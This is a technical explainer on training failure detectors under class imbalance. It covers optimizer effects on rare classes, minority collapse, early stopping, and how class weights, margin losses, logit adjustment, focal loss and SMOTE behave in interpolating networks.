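In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on the delay for idealised versions of these methods. They assume that the developer doesn't know which cases form the rare group, only that the length of its gradient is at most ψ(‖θ‖ + D), where θ is the list of weights, D is a positive constant, and ψ measures the group's influence, which shrinks as the group gets rarer. The "minority aware zone" is the set of weights at which, for at least one rare group within this limit, the next step would raise the common group's loss. Until training enters the zone, no step raises that loss, whichever cases form the rare group.

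For gradient descent, the zone begins where the total gradient is shorter than ψ(‖θ‖ + D). Before entry, the gradient is therefore at least ψD long. The loss falls at a rate equal to the slope times the speed, and gradient descent's speed is itself the length of the gradient, so the rate is at least ψ²D². If the loss starts ΔL above its minimum, entry takes at most ΔL / (ψ²D²). Sign descent and spectral descent move at a speed that doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so ψ enters their bounds only once. Newton's method shrinks the gradient exponentially, which leaves only a logarithm:

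| Method | Upper bound on entry time | Effect on the bound if ψ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ΔL / (ψ²D²) | 10,000 times as long |
| Sign descent | ΔL / (ψD√k) | 100 times as long |
| Spectral descent | ΔL / (ψD√r) | 100 times as long |
| Newton's method | ln(initial gradient length / (ψD)) | 4.6 units longer |

In the table, k is the typical number of weights with a nonzero gradient, and r is the typical number of independent directions in the gradient matrix. The factor √k in favor of sign descent comes from its longer steps, since a step that changes k weights by the same amount is √k times as long as a step that changes one weight by that amount. Developers usually give up part of this advantage by choosing a lower learning rate for Adam.

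The theory leaves out momentum (averaging gradients over past steps), batches and the finite size of steps. Lezane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that sign descent enters the zone sooner on a given problem. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the gradient also shrinks exponentially under gradient descent, so the entry time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ψ. Sign descent still has an advantage there, because its entry time stays below a fixed limit however rare the group is. Entering the zone also doesn't mean the network has started to learn the real failures, since the step may favour another possible rare group.

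Lezane and colleagues checked the theory on two linear regression tasks for which they could compute the entry times. The bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's should grow in proportion to 1/ψ. It grew as 1/ψ^0.90 on one dataset and as 1/ψ^0.37 on the other. At these rates, making ψ 100 times smaller multiplies the ratio by 63 on the first dataset and 5.5 on the second, instead of 100. Only the first result is close to the prediction, although Lezane and colleagues describe the results as close agreement.

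### Tests of SGD, AdamW and Muon

They then compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW and Muon on real networks. In one task, networks used map data to distinguish lodgepole pine from other kinds of forest. The two labels were about equally common, but aspen, one of the other kinds, made up only 1.6% of the data. The second task was CIFAR-10 with a reduced number of cars. For both, Lezane and colleagues switched off momentum and Adam's running averages, which turns AdamW into sign descent with weight decay. The accuracies below are averages over the course of training, and for CIFAR-10 they cover the first 30 iterations:

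| Task | Optimizer | Rare group | Common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | SGD | 51.4% | 88.3% |
| Forest cover | AdamW | 63.9% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% |

On the forest data, AdamW's lead over SGD was 12.5 points for aspen and 2.7 points for the other classes. On CIFAR-10, Muon's lead was 10.4 points for cars and 5.5 points for the other classes. But both cars and the other classes reached 99% accuracy after iteration 40, so the optimizers differed mainly in speed on CIFAR-10.

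The contrast was sharper in language modelling. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on Wikipedia text and counted the rarest 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) as rare. The loss on common tokens fell with SGD, AdamW and Muon. The loss on rare tokens rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but kept rising with SGD for all 2,000 steps. By then, the model trained with Muon predicted rare tokens better than a fully pre-trained model, though it was worse on common ones.

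The set-up comes from *Heavy-tailed class imbalance and why Adam outperforms gradient descent on language models*, in which Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024) argued that Adam's advantage on text comes largely from the many rare words. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) made a related case for Muon in *How Muon's spectral design benefits generalization*, which studies imbalanced data.

Still, training for 2,000 steps can't show that SGD would never learn the rare tokens. Lezane and colleagues list a single learning rate for each optimizer. They used 0.02 for SGD on text, but their survey of published settings includes a rate of about 0.1 for SGD with momentum on a similar model. With better tuning, SGD might have started to improve on rare tokens sooner.

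AdamW looked less helpful in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments by Bachoc and colleagues. With 50 rare images, the relative delay for ResNet-18 was 465% with AdamW and 292% with SGD. Assuming both figures use the 90% threshold, AdamW had the longer relative delay in 14 of 15 comparisons. The two sets of results are compatible because AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner. For example, if AdamW reached it in 10 passes and SGD in 20, the rare class would catch up after about 57 passes with AdamW and 78 with SGD. Changing the optimizer can help the network learn the rare class sooner, but it still learns the common class first.

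### When a fully trained network still misses the rare class

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found a case in which the solution that training approaches favors the common classes. They studied networks that sort examples into several common and several rare classes. The last layer has one list of weights per class, which it combines with the features from earlier layers to score that class. Their simplified model lets training set the features freely but caps the average squared lengths of the features and of the weight lists, as a stand-in for weight decay. Making some classes easier to tell apart therefore leaves less of this allowance for the others. As the imbalance grows, the total loss is lowest when the common classes use nearly all of it.

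In numerical solutions of the model, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the imbalance ratio rises, and above a finite threshold they coincide. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probabilities whatever the input, which Fang and colleagues call *minority collapse*. This threshold is lower when there are fewer rare classes or tighter limits on vector length. The proof covers only the limit of an infinite ratio, but image networks trained for 350 epochs collapsed at about the ratio the model predicted.

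Longer training can't undo this collapse, because the collapsed network has the lowest loss. Weaker weight decay can prevent it by raising the threshold at which it occurs. The collapse merges rare classes with one another, so it can't happen in a detector with only one failure class. A monitor that sorts truck faults into brake, gearbox and engine faults might still detect a fault but lose the ability to tell which kind it is.

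Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to ordinary detectors, in which they kept each rare class at five CIFAR-10 images and added images only to the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000:1, test accuracy on the rare classes fell. Scarcity alone can't explain the drop, but the decision threshold might, because extra common examples lower the predicted odds of every rare class. The experiment measured accuracy, not ranking, so its results can't distinguish a badly trained network from one with a badly placed threshold.

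Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, used Adam to train two-class networks on 30 tabular datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 129. On every dataset, the network classified at least 99% of the common class's training examples correctly within three passes through the data. On most datasets, accuracy on the rare class first fell to zero and recovered later. After at least 250 passes, the networks fitted both classes almost perfectly, but on test data they generally recognised the rare class less well. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the rare examples they learned late.

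The gap between training and test accuracy supports the claim of overfitting but doesn't show that late learning caused it. Many of the datasets had very few rare examples. One had only seven, which leaves one or two for testing. A protein dataset with a ratio of 111:1 but about 1,290 rare examples avoided the early drop, although the network still learned the rare class more slowly. On a network-intrusion dataset with only 22 rare examples, the classes were so far apart that the network learned them at the same rate and recognised both well in testing. When Mustapha and colleagues repeated rare examples at random, recall improved, but large gaps remained on the most imbalanced datasets. Repetition should shorten the delay without adding new information, so this result suggests that scarcity caused much of the harm.

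Bachoc and colleagues saw a similar gap with XGBoost, which builds a classifier by adding decision trees one after another. Between 8 and 83 seconds into training on the census data, accuracy on high-income women, a rare group in that data, rose from 67% to 85% for training examples but stayed at 60% for test examples.

### Stopping before the network learns the rare class

Even a temporary delay can keep a classifier from learning to recognize failures if training ends too soon. Developers often stop when the average loss on held-out cases no longer improves, but at low prevalence, better recognition of failures barely lowers this average. For example, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that gives every case a failure probability of 0.001 has an average loss of 0.0079, so even perfect recognition of failures couldn't lower the loss by more than that. A rule that stops training unless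 the loss improves by 0.01 would therefore end it before the network had learned what failures look like.

Stopping training based on overall accuracy has the same problem. On the car and truck photographs, Bachoc and colleagues' network reached 99% overall training accuracy after 100 passes, but its loss on the rare group was still high. A network with 99% accuracy can miss a third of a group that makes up 3% of the data. Reaching 99% accuracy on the rare group took 140 passes from a random start and 600 from an unfavorable one. Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend larger networks and longer training.

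That advice has a limit, since the extra training time in the XGBoost results brought no improvement on new cases from the rare group. Developers should instead track recall on held-out failures at a fixed false positive rate, and stop training when it no longer rises. This requires enough held-out failures for a reliable measurement, which is difficult when there are hardly enough to train on.

### An experiment that could settle the question

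Some evidence suggests that early domination needn't do lasting harm. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues found that tuning ordinary training choices, such as the batch size, the optimizer and data augmentation, could match methods designed for imbalance. This suggests that any damage from early domination can be repaired without a specialised method. But the batch size and the optimizer also affect how the two classes' gradients combine, so tuning may have worked partly by reducing domination.

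A better test would keep the number of failures fixed, for example at 500, and vary only the number of normal cases. One group of networks would train with equalised per-class gradients until the risk of a minority initial drop had passed, then switch to ordinary training. The other group would use ordinary training from the start. Researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each group and continue every run until the average training loss on failures reached the same low value. They would then compare recall on a test set with thousands of failures, using a false positive rate of 0.1% to remove the effect of the default threshold.

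If neglecting failures early in training does lasting harm, the networks that avoided it should catch more failures, and their lead should grow as the number of normal cases rises. If both groups catch equally many, domination only delays learning. If both do poorly at every ratio of normal cases to failures and improve only when trained on more than 500 failures, the main problem is having too few examples of failures.

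## Whether class weights change a network that fits its training data

Class weighting is the usual remedy for gradient domination. At a 99:1 class ratio, multiplying the loss of each failure by 99 makes the two classes contribute about equally to the gradient at the start of training. In a model that learns the true probabilities, the weight also raises every logit by ln 99, or about 4.6, however long training lasts. But in an interpolating network, which has enough capacity to classify every training example correctly, the weight can lose almost all of its effect. After long training, the detector may be nearly the same as one trained without weights.

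### Cats, dogs and a wide range of weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They multiplied the loss of one class by factors as small as 1/256, trained for 1,000 passes through the data and repeated each run from nine random starts. They measured the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

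Early in training, this share followed the class weights. By the end it showed no clear relation to them, even though the weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine starts, which smooth out chance differences. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start.

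The effect faded slowly, starting long after the network fitted every training image. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern with BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the training data, but the most heavily weighted versions needed more than 100 to settle.

Some of the effect of class weights remained with early stopping or with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the network's parameters. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help preserve the effect.

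They also tested whether weighting could correct for class imbalance. They removed images of one class and reduced the weight of the other by the same factor. The imbalance made the networks assign too many test images to the larger class, and the weighting didn't correct this.

Vo (*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, 2025) repeated the cat and dog test with weights from 1:128 to 128:1. After about 230 passes, the networks classified about half of the test images as dogs at every weight. L2 regularisation again preserved part of the effect when the classes were equally large. When one class had 4 to 16 times as many images, weighting didn't help, with or without L2. The replication needs some caution because Vo's networks scored only about 50% on telling animals from vehicles, a task on which Francazi and colleagues' networks reached 94% average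 recall.

Both experiments measured decisions at the default threshold. They show that the expected shift in decisions from a class weight disappears, but they do not show whether the weight ever changed how the network ranked cases.

### How training outgrows a class weight

The explanation lies in the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Let m be an example's logit, with the sign chosen so that a positive m means a correct classification. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying by a class weight w gives

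w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weighted failure therefore counts as much as an unweighted one whose logit is lower by ln w. With a weight of 99, a further rise of 4.6 in the failure's logit cancels the effect of the weight.

In a linear classifier, m equals the example's distance from the decision boundary multiplied by ‖θ‖, the length of the list of parameters. Measured as a distance, the weight is an offset of

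ln w / ‖θ‖

For w = 99, the offset is 0.46 when the length is 10 and 0.0046 when it is 1,000.

Suppose a line has one failure at +1 and one normal case at −1. Without class weights, the boundary lies at 0. If the failure has weight w, the loss is lowest with the boundary at −ln w / (2‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. A weight of 99 therefore moves the boundary 0.23 towards the normal case when ‖θ‖ is 10, but only 0.0023 when ‖θ‖ is 1,000.

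Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling all the parameters lowers every loss without moving the boundary, so the length keeps growing. As it grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. At a length of 10, an example at distance 2 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one at distance 1. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that a linear classifier trained in this way moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. A class weight of 99 has the same effect as 99 copies of each failure, and copies don't change which examples are nearest.

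This argument also applies to the imbalance that the weight was meant to correct. If 99 identical normal cases were at −1, they would move the unweighted boundary 0.23 towards the failure at a length of 10, and that shift would also shrink as the length grew.

Unlike copies, real normal cases differ from one another. Suppose each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0 for normal cases and 6 for failures. The highest value among 10,000 normal cases is typically about 3.9, and the lowest among ten failures is about 4.5. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between them, at about 4.2, and no class weight can move it. Training on only ten of the normal cases would move it to about 3, halfway between the averages. This may be why removing images changed the decisions of Byrd and Lipton's networks when weighting did not.

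### How fast the effect fades

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier approaches the same maximum-margin direction for any set of weights between 1/M and M. Up to a constant, the remaining gap after t steps is at most

(ln n + D + M) / (γ* ln t)

n is the number of examples, and γ* is the largest possible margin. D measures the mismatch between each example's weight and how much the maximum-margin boundary depends on that example. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change the speed of training but not the final boundary. Training is fastest when the weights favour examples near the boundary, but a class weight gives easy and hard failures the same weight.

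The bound shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. In the example with two points, the logits grow roughly as ln t at a learning rate of about 1. A class weight of 99 still moves the boundary by about 0.33 after a thousand steps and 0.17 after a million. Training therefore can't realistically reach a length of 1,000 in that example. It can when the nearest examples are much closer to the boundary, but then an offset of 0.0046 is also a larger share of the margin.

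So class weights can keep much of their effect on a linear classifier for longer than any developer would train it. They may stop changing a large network's decisions sooner. If most test images have logits in the tens, a shift of a few units changes few decisions.

Xu and colleagues extended part of the result to networks with several layers. They showed that as regularisation weakens towards zero, the margin approaches the same maximum whatever the class weights. The proof doesn't cover networks with offsets, and two networks with equal margins can still have different decision boundaries, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes mainly from experiments.

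### A loss that falls more slowly

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blamed the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They replaced it with a polynomial one. For m at or above a switching point β, their loss is

1 / (m − (β − 1))^α

and below β it can be an ordinary logistic loss. With β = 1 this is simply 1/m^α. A class weight now acts as a factor on the margin, and a factor keeps its effect as the parameters grow. In the example with two points, the loss is lowest when the failure's margin is w^(1/(α+1)) times that of the normal case. For w = 99 and α = 1, that is about ten times:

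| Length of parameter list | Boundary with cross-entropy | Boundary with polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.23 | −0.82 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.82 |
| 1,000 | −0.002 | −0.82 |

The slower tail also preserves the effect of imbalance. With 99 unweighted normal cases at −1, the boundary would settle at +0.82, close to the failure. Developers who use this loss on imbalanced data therefore have to weight it.

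Wang and colleagues analysed linear classifiers with far more features than training examples, where each class forms a cluster. Under severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on a balanced test set. With a loss that has a polynomial tail and a class weight close to τ³, where τ is the imbalance ratio, the error can approach zero as the data grow.

With so many features, each example mostly raises its own logit m, at a rate proportional to w/m² when α = 1, so m grows in proportion to w^(1/3). Common examples are τ times as numerous, so the two classes contribute equally when w^(1/3) = τ, or w = τ³. At a 10:1 imbalance, this requires a weight of 1,000.

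But this theorem is about errors at a fixed threshold of zero. A rough calculation with the settings of one of their simulations (100 examples, a million features and an imbalance of about 10:1) suggests that the threshold is the main problem. The maximum-margin classifier misses about one rare case in six, and the reweighted classifier about one in 600. Yet the average scores of the two classes are about 10 standard deviations apart with the maximum-margin classifier and only 6 with the reweighted one. Moving the maximum-margin classifier's threshold would therefore give fewer errors than reweighting. Reweighting does worse because heavy weights make the classifier depend mostly on the nine rare examples, which adds noise to its scores.

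### Wider margins for rarer classes

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, set out to give rare classes larger margins directly. They started from a bound on test error in which a class with n examples and margin γ contributes an amount proportional to 1/(γ√n). Moving the boundary increases one class's margin by as much as it reduces the other's. With the sum γ₁ + γ₂ fixed, the total is lowest when

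γ ∝ 1 / n^(1/4)

At a class ratio of 99:1, the rare class should have a margin about 3.2 times as large as the common class's. The LDAM loss subtracts Δ = C/n^(1/4) from the logit of an example's true class before computing the cross-entropy, where n is the number of training examples in that class and C is a constant that developers tune.

Subtracting a constant Δ from the logit has the same long-run effect as a class weight, so Δ could become negligible as the network's logits grow. Cao and colleagues prevent this by scaling both the last hidden layer's features and the last layer's weights to length 1, which limits the size of the logits and keeps Δ a fixed share of the margin.

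They also changed when class weights apply. Their deferred schedule trains without class weights until the last drop in the learning rate and only then adds them. The table shows errors on a balanced test set for two versions of CIFAR-10, both with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest:

| Method | Five rare classes of equal size | Sizes falling gradually |
|---|---|---|
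| Cross-entropy | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Focal loss | 36.1% | 29.6% |
| Effective-number weights | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| LDAM | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Same margin for every class, deferred weights | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| LDAM, deferred weights | 23.1% | 23.0% |

Adding deferred weights to LDAM reduced the error by 10.3 points in the first version. Class weights can clearly matter in a network trained in the usual way, with L2 regularisation and a limited number of passes over the data.

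The benefit of deferring class weights is hard to reconcile with the gradient-domination view. If early domination did the damage, weights should help most at the start. Cao and colleagues tested the networks' features by training new linear classifiers on them with a large balanced dataset. They found that, before the learning rate dropped, networks weighted from the start had worse features than unweighted ones. They do not claim to fully understand why deferring the weights works.

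A possible explanation is that class weighting corrects the length of the rare class's gradient but not the noise in its direction. If a batch contains a single failure with a weight of 99, that example largely determines the step. Francazi and colleagues prevented the minority initial drop by using class-balanced batches, which contain many failures, but rescaling the gradients of ordinary batches did not prevent it. But Cao and colleagues also found worse features when they resampled from the start, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

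In an experiment on film reviews, 90% of the negative reviews were removed from the training set. Without weights, the network misclassified 70.8% of negative reviews and 2.9% of positive ones. Ordinary class weights changed these errors to 42.1% and 5.2%, and LDAM with deferred weights changed them to 30.8% and 4.9%. LDAM with deferred weights had lower error than ordinary weighting on both classes, so a change of threshold alone can't explain the difference. The improvement over the unweighted network could still come partly from the threshold.

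### Adding to the logits or multiplying them

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues analysed in 2020, uses each class's share π of the training data. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes two versions. One subtracts τ ln π from each class's logit after training, where τ is now a strength that developers choose. The other adds τ ln π to each logit inside the training loss and leaves it out when the network is in use.

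For a detector, adjusting the logits after training just moves the threshold. With τ = 1 and a 99:1 class ratio, the adjustment adds 4.6 to the failure logit. This gives the best balanced accuracy if the network's probabilities are correct, but an interpolating network's probabilities often are not. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the method needs a model calibrated on the training distribution. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the method assumes each class looks the same in training and testing, while networks generalise poorly from the few examples of a rare class.

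*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class shares in the training data with the average probabilities the model predicts. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two large image datasets.

Adjusting the logits inside the loss also changes training. If τ is 1 and the network's own logits start at zero, the initial predicted probability of failure is 1% rather than 50%, so the two classes' gradients on the offset cancel from the first step. The network can skip the phase in which its predictions fall to the base rate, though it still has to learn from a weak signal afterwards. Late in training, the adjustment multiplies the loss of each failure by 99^τ and divides the loss of each normal case by the same factor. It then acts as a class weight of 99^(2τ), and its effect fades in the same way.

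Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined several corrections in the vector-scaling loss:

ω ln(1 + e^ι e^(−Δm))

Each class has its own weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier Δ. When a linear classifier can separate the data, ω and ι provably have no effect on the boundary it approaches. The multipliers do affect it, making each class's margin inversely proportional to its Δ. With Δ = 1/3 for failures and 1 for normal cases, the failures get three times the margin. In the example with two points, the boundary approaches −0.5.

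At the start of training, the same multipliers make gradient domination worse. When all logits are zero, Δ scales an example's gradient just as a class weight would. Each failure's gradient is then a third as large, and the ratio between the two classes' total gradients rises from 99 to 297. The additive terms can offset this, so Kini and colleagues use both, the additive terms mainly for the start of training and the multipliers for the end.

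On CIFAR-10 with class sizes that fell gradually, at a ratio of 100:1 between the largest and smallest, a multiplier alone reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes. Including the additive terms raised this to about 97% and also improved test accuracy. After 300 passes the two methods had nearly the same test accuracy, as the theory predicts.

The theory is worse at predicting which method works best in practice. On the same data, the best additive correction and the full loss both reached 80.8% test accuracy, compared with 72.6% for class weights and 71.9% for plain cross-entropy. An additive correction should be useless in the limit, but most training stops well before it. Kini and colleagues tuned settings on the test images, so the tuned methods' scores are somewhat optimistic.

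### Focal loss and effective-number weights

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right. If q is the predicted probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q

At the start, every q is 0.5, so the extra factor is the same for all examples and the common class still dominates. Later, with γ = 2 and a predicted failure probability of 1%, the factor is 0.0001 for a normal case and 0.98 for a failure. A classifier that ignores its input would therefore settle at a failure probability of about 15% rather than 1%.

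A network trained with focal loss also drifts toward the maximum margin. For large m, both 1 − q and −ln q are close to e^(−m), so the loss is close to e^(−(γ+1)m). This tail is still exponential and is the same for both classes. Adding a class weight w creates an offset of ln w / ((γ + 1)‖θ‖), which for γ = 2 is a third of the offset under cross-entropy at the same ‖θ‖. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, focal loss on its own was hardly better than cross-entropy.

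Effective-number weights, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, are class weights of a more moderate size. They divide each class's loss by

(1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

instead of by the number of examples n. For small classes this is close to n, but it levels off at 1/(1 − β) for large ones. With β = 0.999, 100 failures count as about 95 and 9,900 normal cases as about 1,000, so the weight on failures is about 10.5 instead of 99. This avoids some of the harm that very large weights do to the common class. But the weight still multiplies the cross-entropy loss, so an interpolating network can outgrow it like any other.

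### The corrections compared on the same photographs

Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on cats and dogs at 10:1, with 4,000 cats and 400 dogs for training. They trained the networks until these fitted every training image, except where the table says otherwise, and averaged the results over ten random starts. The test set had 1,000 images of each:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
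| Cross-entropy | 60.5% |
| Cross-entropy, class weight of 10 | 57.8% |
| Cross-entropy, class weight of 10, stopped early | 62.5% |
| Cross-entropy, equal classes after discarding cats | 58.5% |
| LDAM | 58.7% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss, τ = 3 | 66.9% |
| Polynomial tail, class weight of 1,000 | 67.3% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 69.3% |

As expected, the ordinary class weight did not help at the end of training. The polynomial tail helped, but only with a suitable weight. When α was 1, accuracy was 56.4% without weights, 60.4% with a weight of 10 and 63.0% with a weight of about 32.

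The vector-scaling loss reached only 58.6% when Wang and colleagues searched the range of settings Kini and colleagues recommended. After a wider search, it used τ = 3, as the logit-adjusted loss did. At 10:1, this additive correction has the same long-run effect as a class weight of one million. The additive term can be that large without disrupting training because the push from a single example stays below 1, whereas a class weight multiplies the push.

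None of these corrections makes up for missing data. Training on about 400 images of each class gave an accuracy of 58.5%, while Byrd and Lipton's networks, which had a similar design, reached 80–85% with 5,000 of each. Because the classes were the same size, neither gradient domination nor a threshold set by the base rate can explain the lower accuracy. The training settings differed somewhat, but most of the difference of more than 20 points probably comes from having fewer images.

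Similar problems arise with rare groups inside a class, such as an unusual kind of failure. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that reweighting such groups does little in overparameterised networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit the training data. They had found earlier that reweighting is useful only with regularisation.

Kini and colleagues tested group corrections on bird photographs in which water birds on a land background made up 1.2% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.1% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with additive corrections and 76.7% with the vector-scaling loss. These corrections require a group label for every training example, which developers rarely have for kinds of failure they haven't yet recognised.

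### When class weights keep their force

Class weights have a lasting effect on a model that can't separate its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a linear model's parameters then settle at finite values in the directions where the classes overlap, and that these values depend on the weights. Vo compared logistic regression with a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression can't separate the crescents with a straight line, and its boundary continued to favour the class with the larger weight. The network separated them completely at every weight.

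Even when classes overlap in the real world, class weights can have little effect on a network that fits its training data. Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of their training images, so a classifier could fit them all only by memorising. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the class weights still had little effect.

Linear probes on a large model's activations can easily separate their training data. A probe with an offset and d activations can separate almost any set of up to d + 1 examples, whatever their labels, so a probe with 4,000 activations will usually fit all of 2,000 training transcripts. L2 regularisation stops the parameters from growing, so a class weight of 99 keeps an offset of 0.46 if the parameter vector's length settles at 10, or 1.5 if it settles at 3. The effect of the same class weight therefore depends on the strength of regularisation. Byrd and Lipton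 object to this dependence because a penalty meant to limit overfitting shouldn't also set how heavily a missed failure counts. Developers who use class weights with L2 regularisation should tune the two together on held-out cases.

Class weights also keep their effect when fine-tuning is short. A monitor fine-tuned for three or four passes gets far fewer than the 100 or more that BERT needed before the effect faded. The BERT figure comes from a single language task with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so the number of passes may differ for other models and optimizers.

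Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training so that a network has time to learn the rare class, but longer training also weakens the effect of class weights. A developer who follows this advice can't rely on the weights to set the balance between misses and false alarms. Choosing the threshold on held-out cases after training is safer because it works whether or not the weights still have an effect.

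## Whether resampling improves detection or only moves the threshold

Developers can rebalance the training data instead of weighting the loss, by copying failures, discarding normal cases or generating artificial failures until the two classes are about the same size. In a flexible model with enough data, this should shift every logit by a constant, as a class weight does, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Resampling therefore improves detection only if it raises recall at a fixed false positive rate.

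### Copying, discarding and interpolating

Suppose a training set has 9,900 normal cases and 100 failures. Random oversampling draws from the 100 failures with replacement until it has 9,900, which nearly doubles the training set to 19,800 cases. Random undersampling keeps 100 normal cases chosen at random and discards the other 9,800, which leaves a training set of 200.

Copying rare examples causes problems for algorithms that count examples. Many decision trees require at least five training cases in each final group, so that the tree can't memorise single cases. Five copies of one failure satisfy this rule, and the tree can then draw a tiny region around each failure it has seen. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) enlarged the rare class of a mammography dataset by 100% to 500%. At the higher levels, trees trained on copies grew much larger and recognised rare cases less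 well than trees trained on artificial examples.

SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) is their method for making the artificial examples. For a failure xᵢ, it finds the nearest other failures, usually five, and picks one of them, xⱼ, at random. It then places a new failure somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one faulty truck had an oil temperature of 90 and a pressure of 2.0, its neighbour had 100 and 3.0, and λ is 0.3, the artificial failure has 93 and 2.3. SMOTE repeats this until there are enough failures.

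SMOTE assumes that any point between two failures is also a failure. This is reasonable when failures form a cluster, but a point halfway between a brake fault and a gearbox fault may describe a healthy truck. The risk is greatest when failures are few. With only six, the five nearest neighbours of each failure are all the others, however different they are. SMOTE also can't generate a failure more extreme than the ones on record, because every new point lies between two existing ones.

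With many measurements, interpolation distorts the data in another way. Nearest neighbours are then hardly more alike than two failures picked at random. If xᵢ and xⱼ are independent and each measurement has variance σ², the new point has an average variance of

σ² × average of [(1 − λ)² + λ²] = ⅔σ²

The artificial failures that SMOTE creates have the same average as real ones but vary a third less. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), cites experiments by Blagus and Lusa in which, on such data, SMOTE corrected the bias towards the common class less than plain undersampling did.

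### The same average gradient with different noise

Weighting and resampling give the same gradient on average, but their individual batches differ a great deal. If 1% of cases are failures, a batch of 64 random cases has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of containing none, so more than half of the training steps use only normal cases, whatever the class weight.

Suppose a developer chooses weights so that each class has half of the total influence. Each failure then counts 50 times and each normal case about half a time. If we measure the rare class's contribution to a step in units of the average failure's gradient, the batches look like this:

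| Failures in the batch | Share of batches | Rare class's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.78 |
| 2 or more | 13% | 1.56 or more |

With weighting, failures contribute 0.5 on average, whereas in a balanced batch of 32 failures and 32 normal cases they contribute 0.5 at every step. The variance caused by differences among failures is also 50 times as large with weighting, because one or two failures stand in for 32. Balanced batches also prevented the minority initial drop, an early fall in performance on the rare class, while rescaling the gradients of ordinary batches did not.

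In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) confirmed this advantage in experiments on regression, classification and learning from recorded decisions. They attribute it partly to stability. Suppose the loss on one example is a parabola and an ordinary step removes a tenth of the remaining error. A weight of 50 makes the step 50 times as long, so it overshoots and leaves −4 times the error. Repeating such steps would make the error grow without limit, whereas fifty ordinary steps reduce it to 0.5% of its original size. Cross-entropy limits the gradient from each example, so training would swing back and forth rather than diverge, but a large weight still forces developers to lower the learning rate.

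None of this changes the minimum of the loss, so if resampling outperforms weighting, the result is evidence about the path training takes. It doesn't show that rebalancing beats training on the original data.

### Turning the scores back into probabilities

A developer who keeps a random fraction b of the normal cases makes failures 1/b times as common relative to them. In terms of odds, King and Zeng's intercept correction is then

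true odds = b × the model's odds

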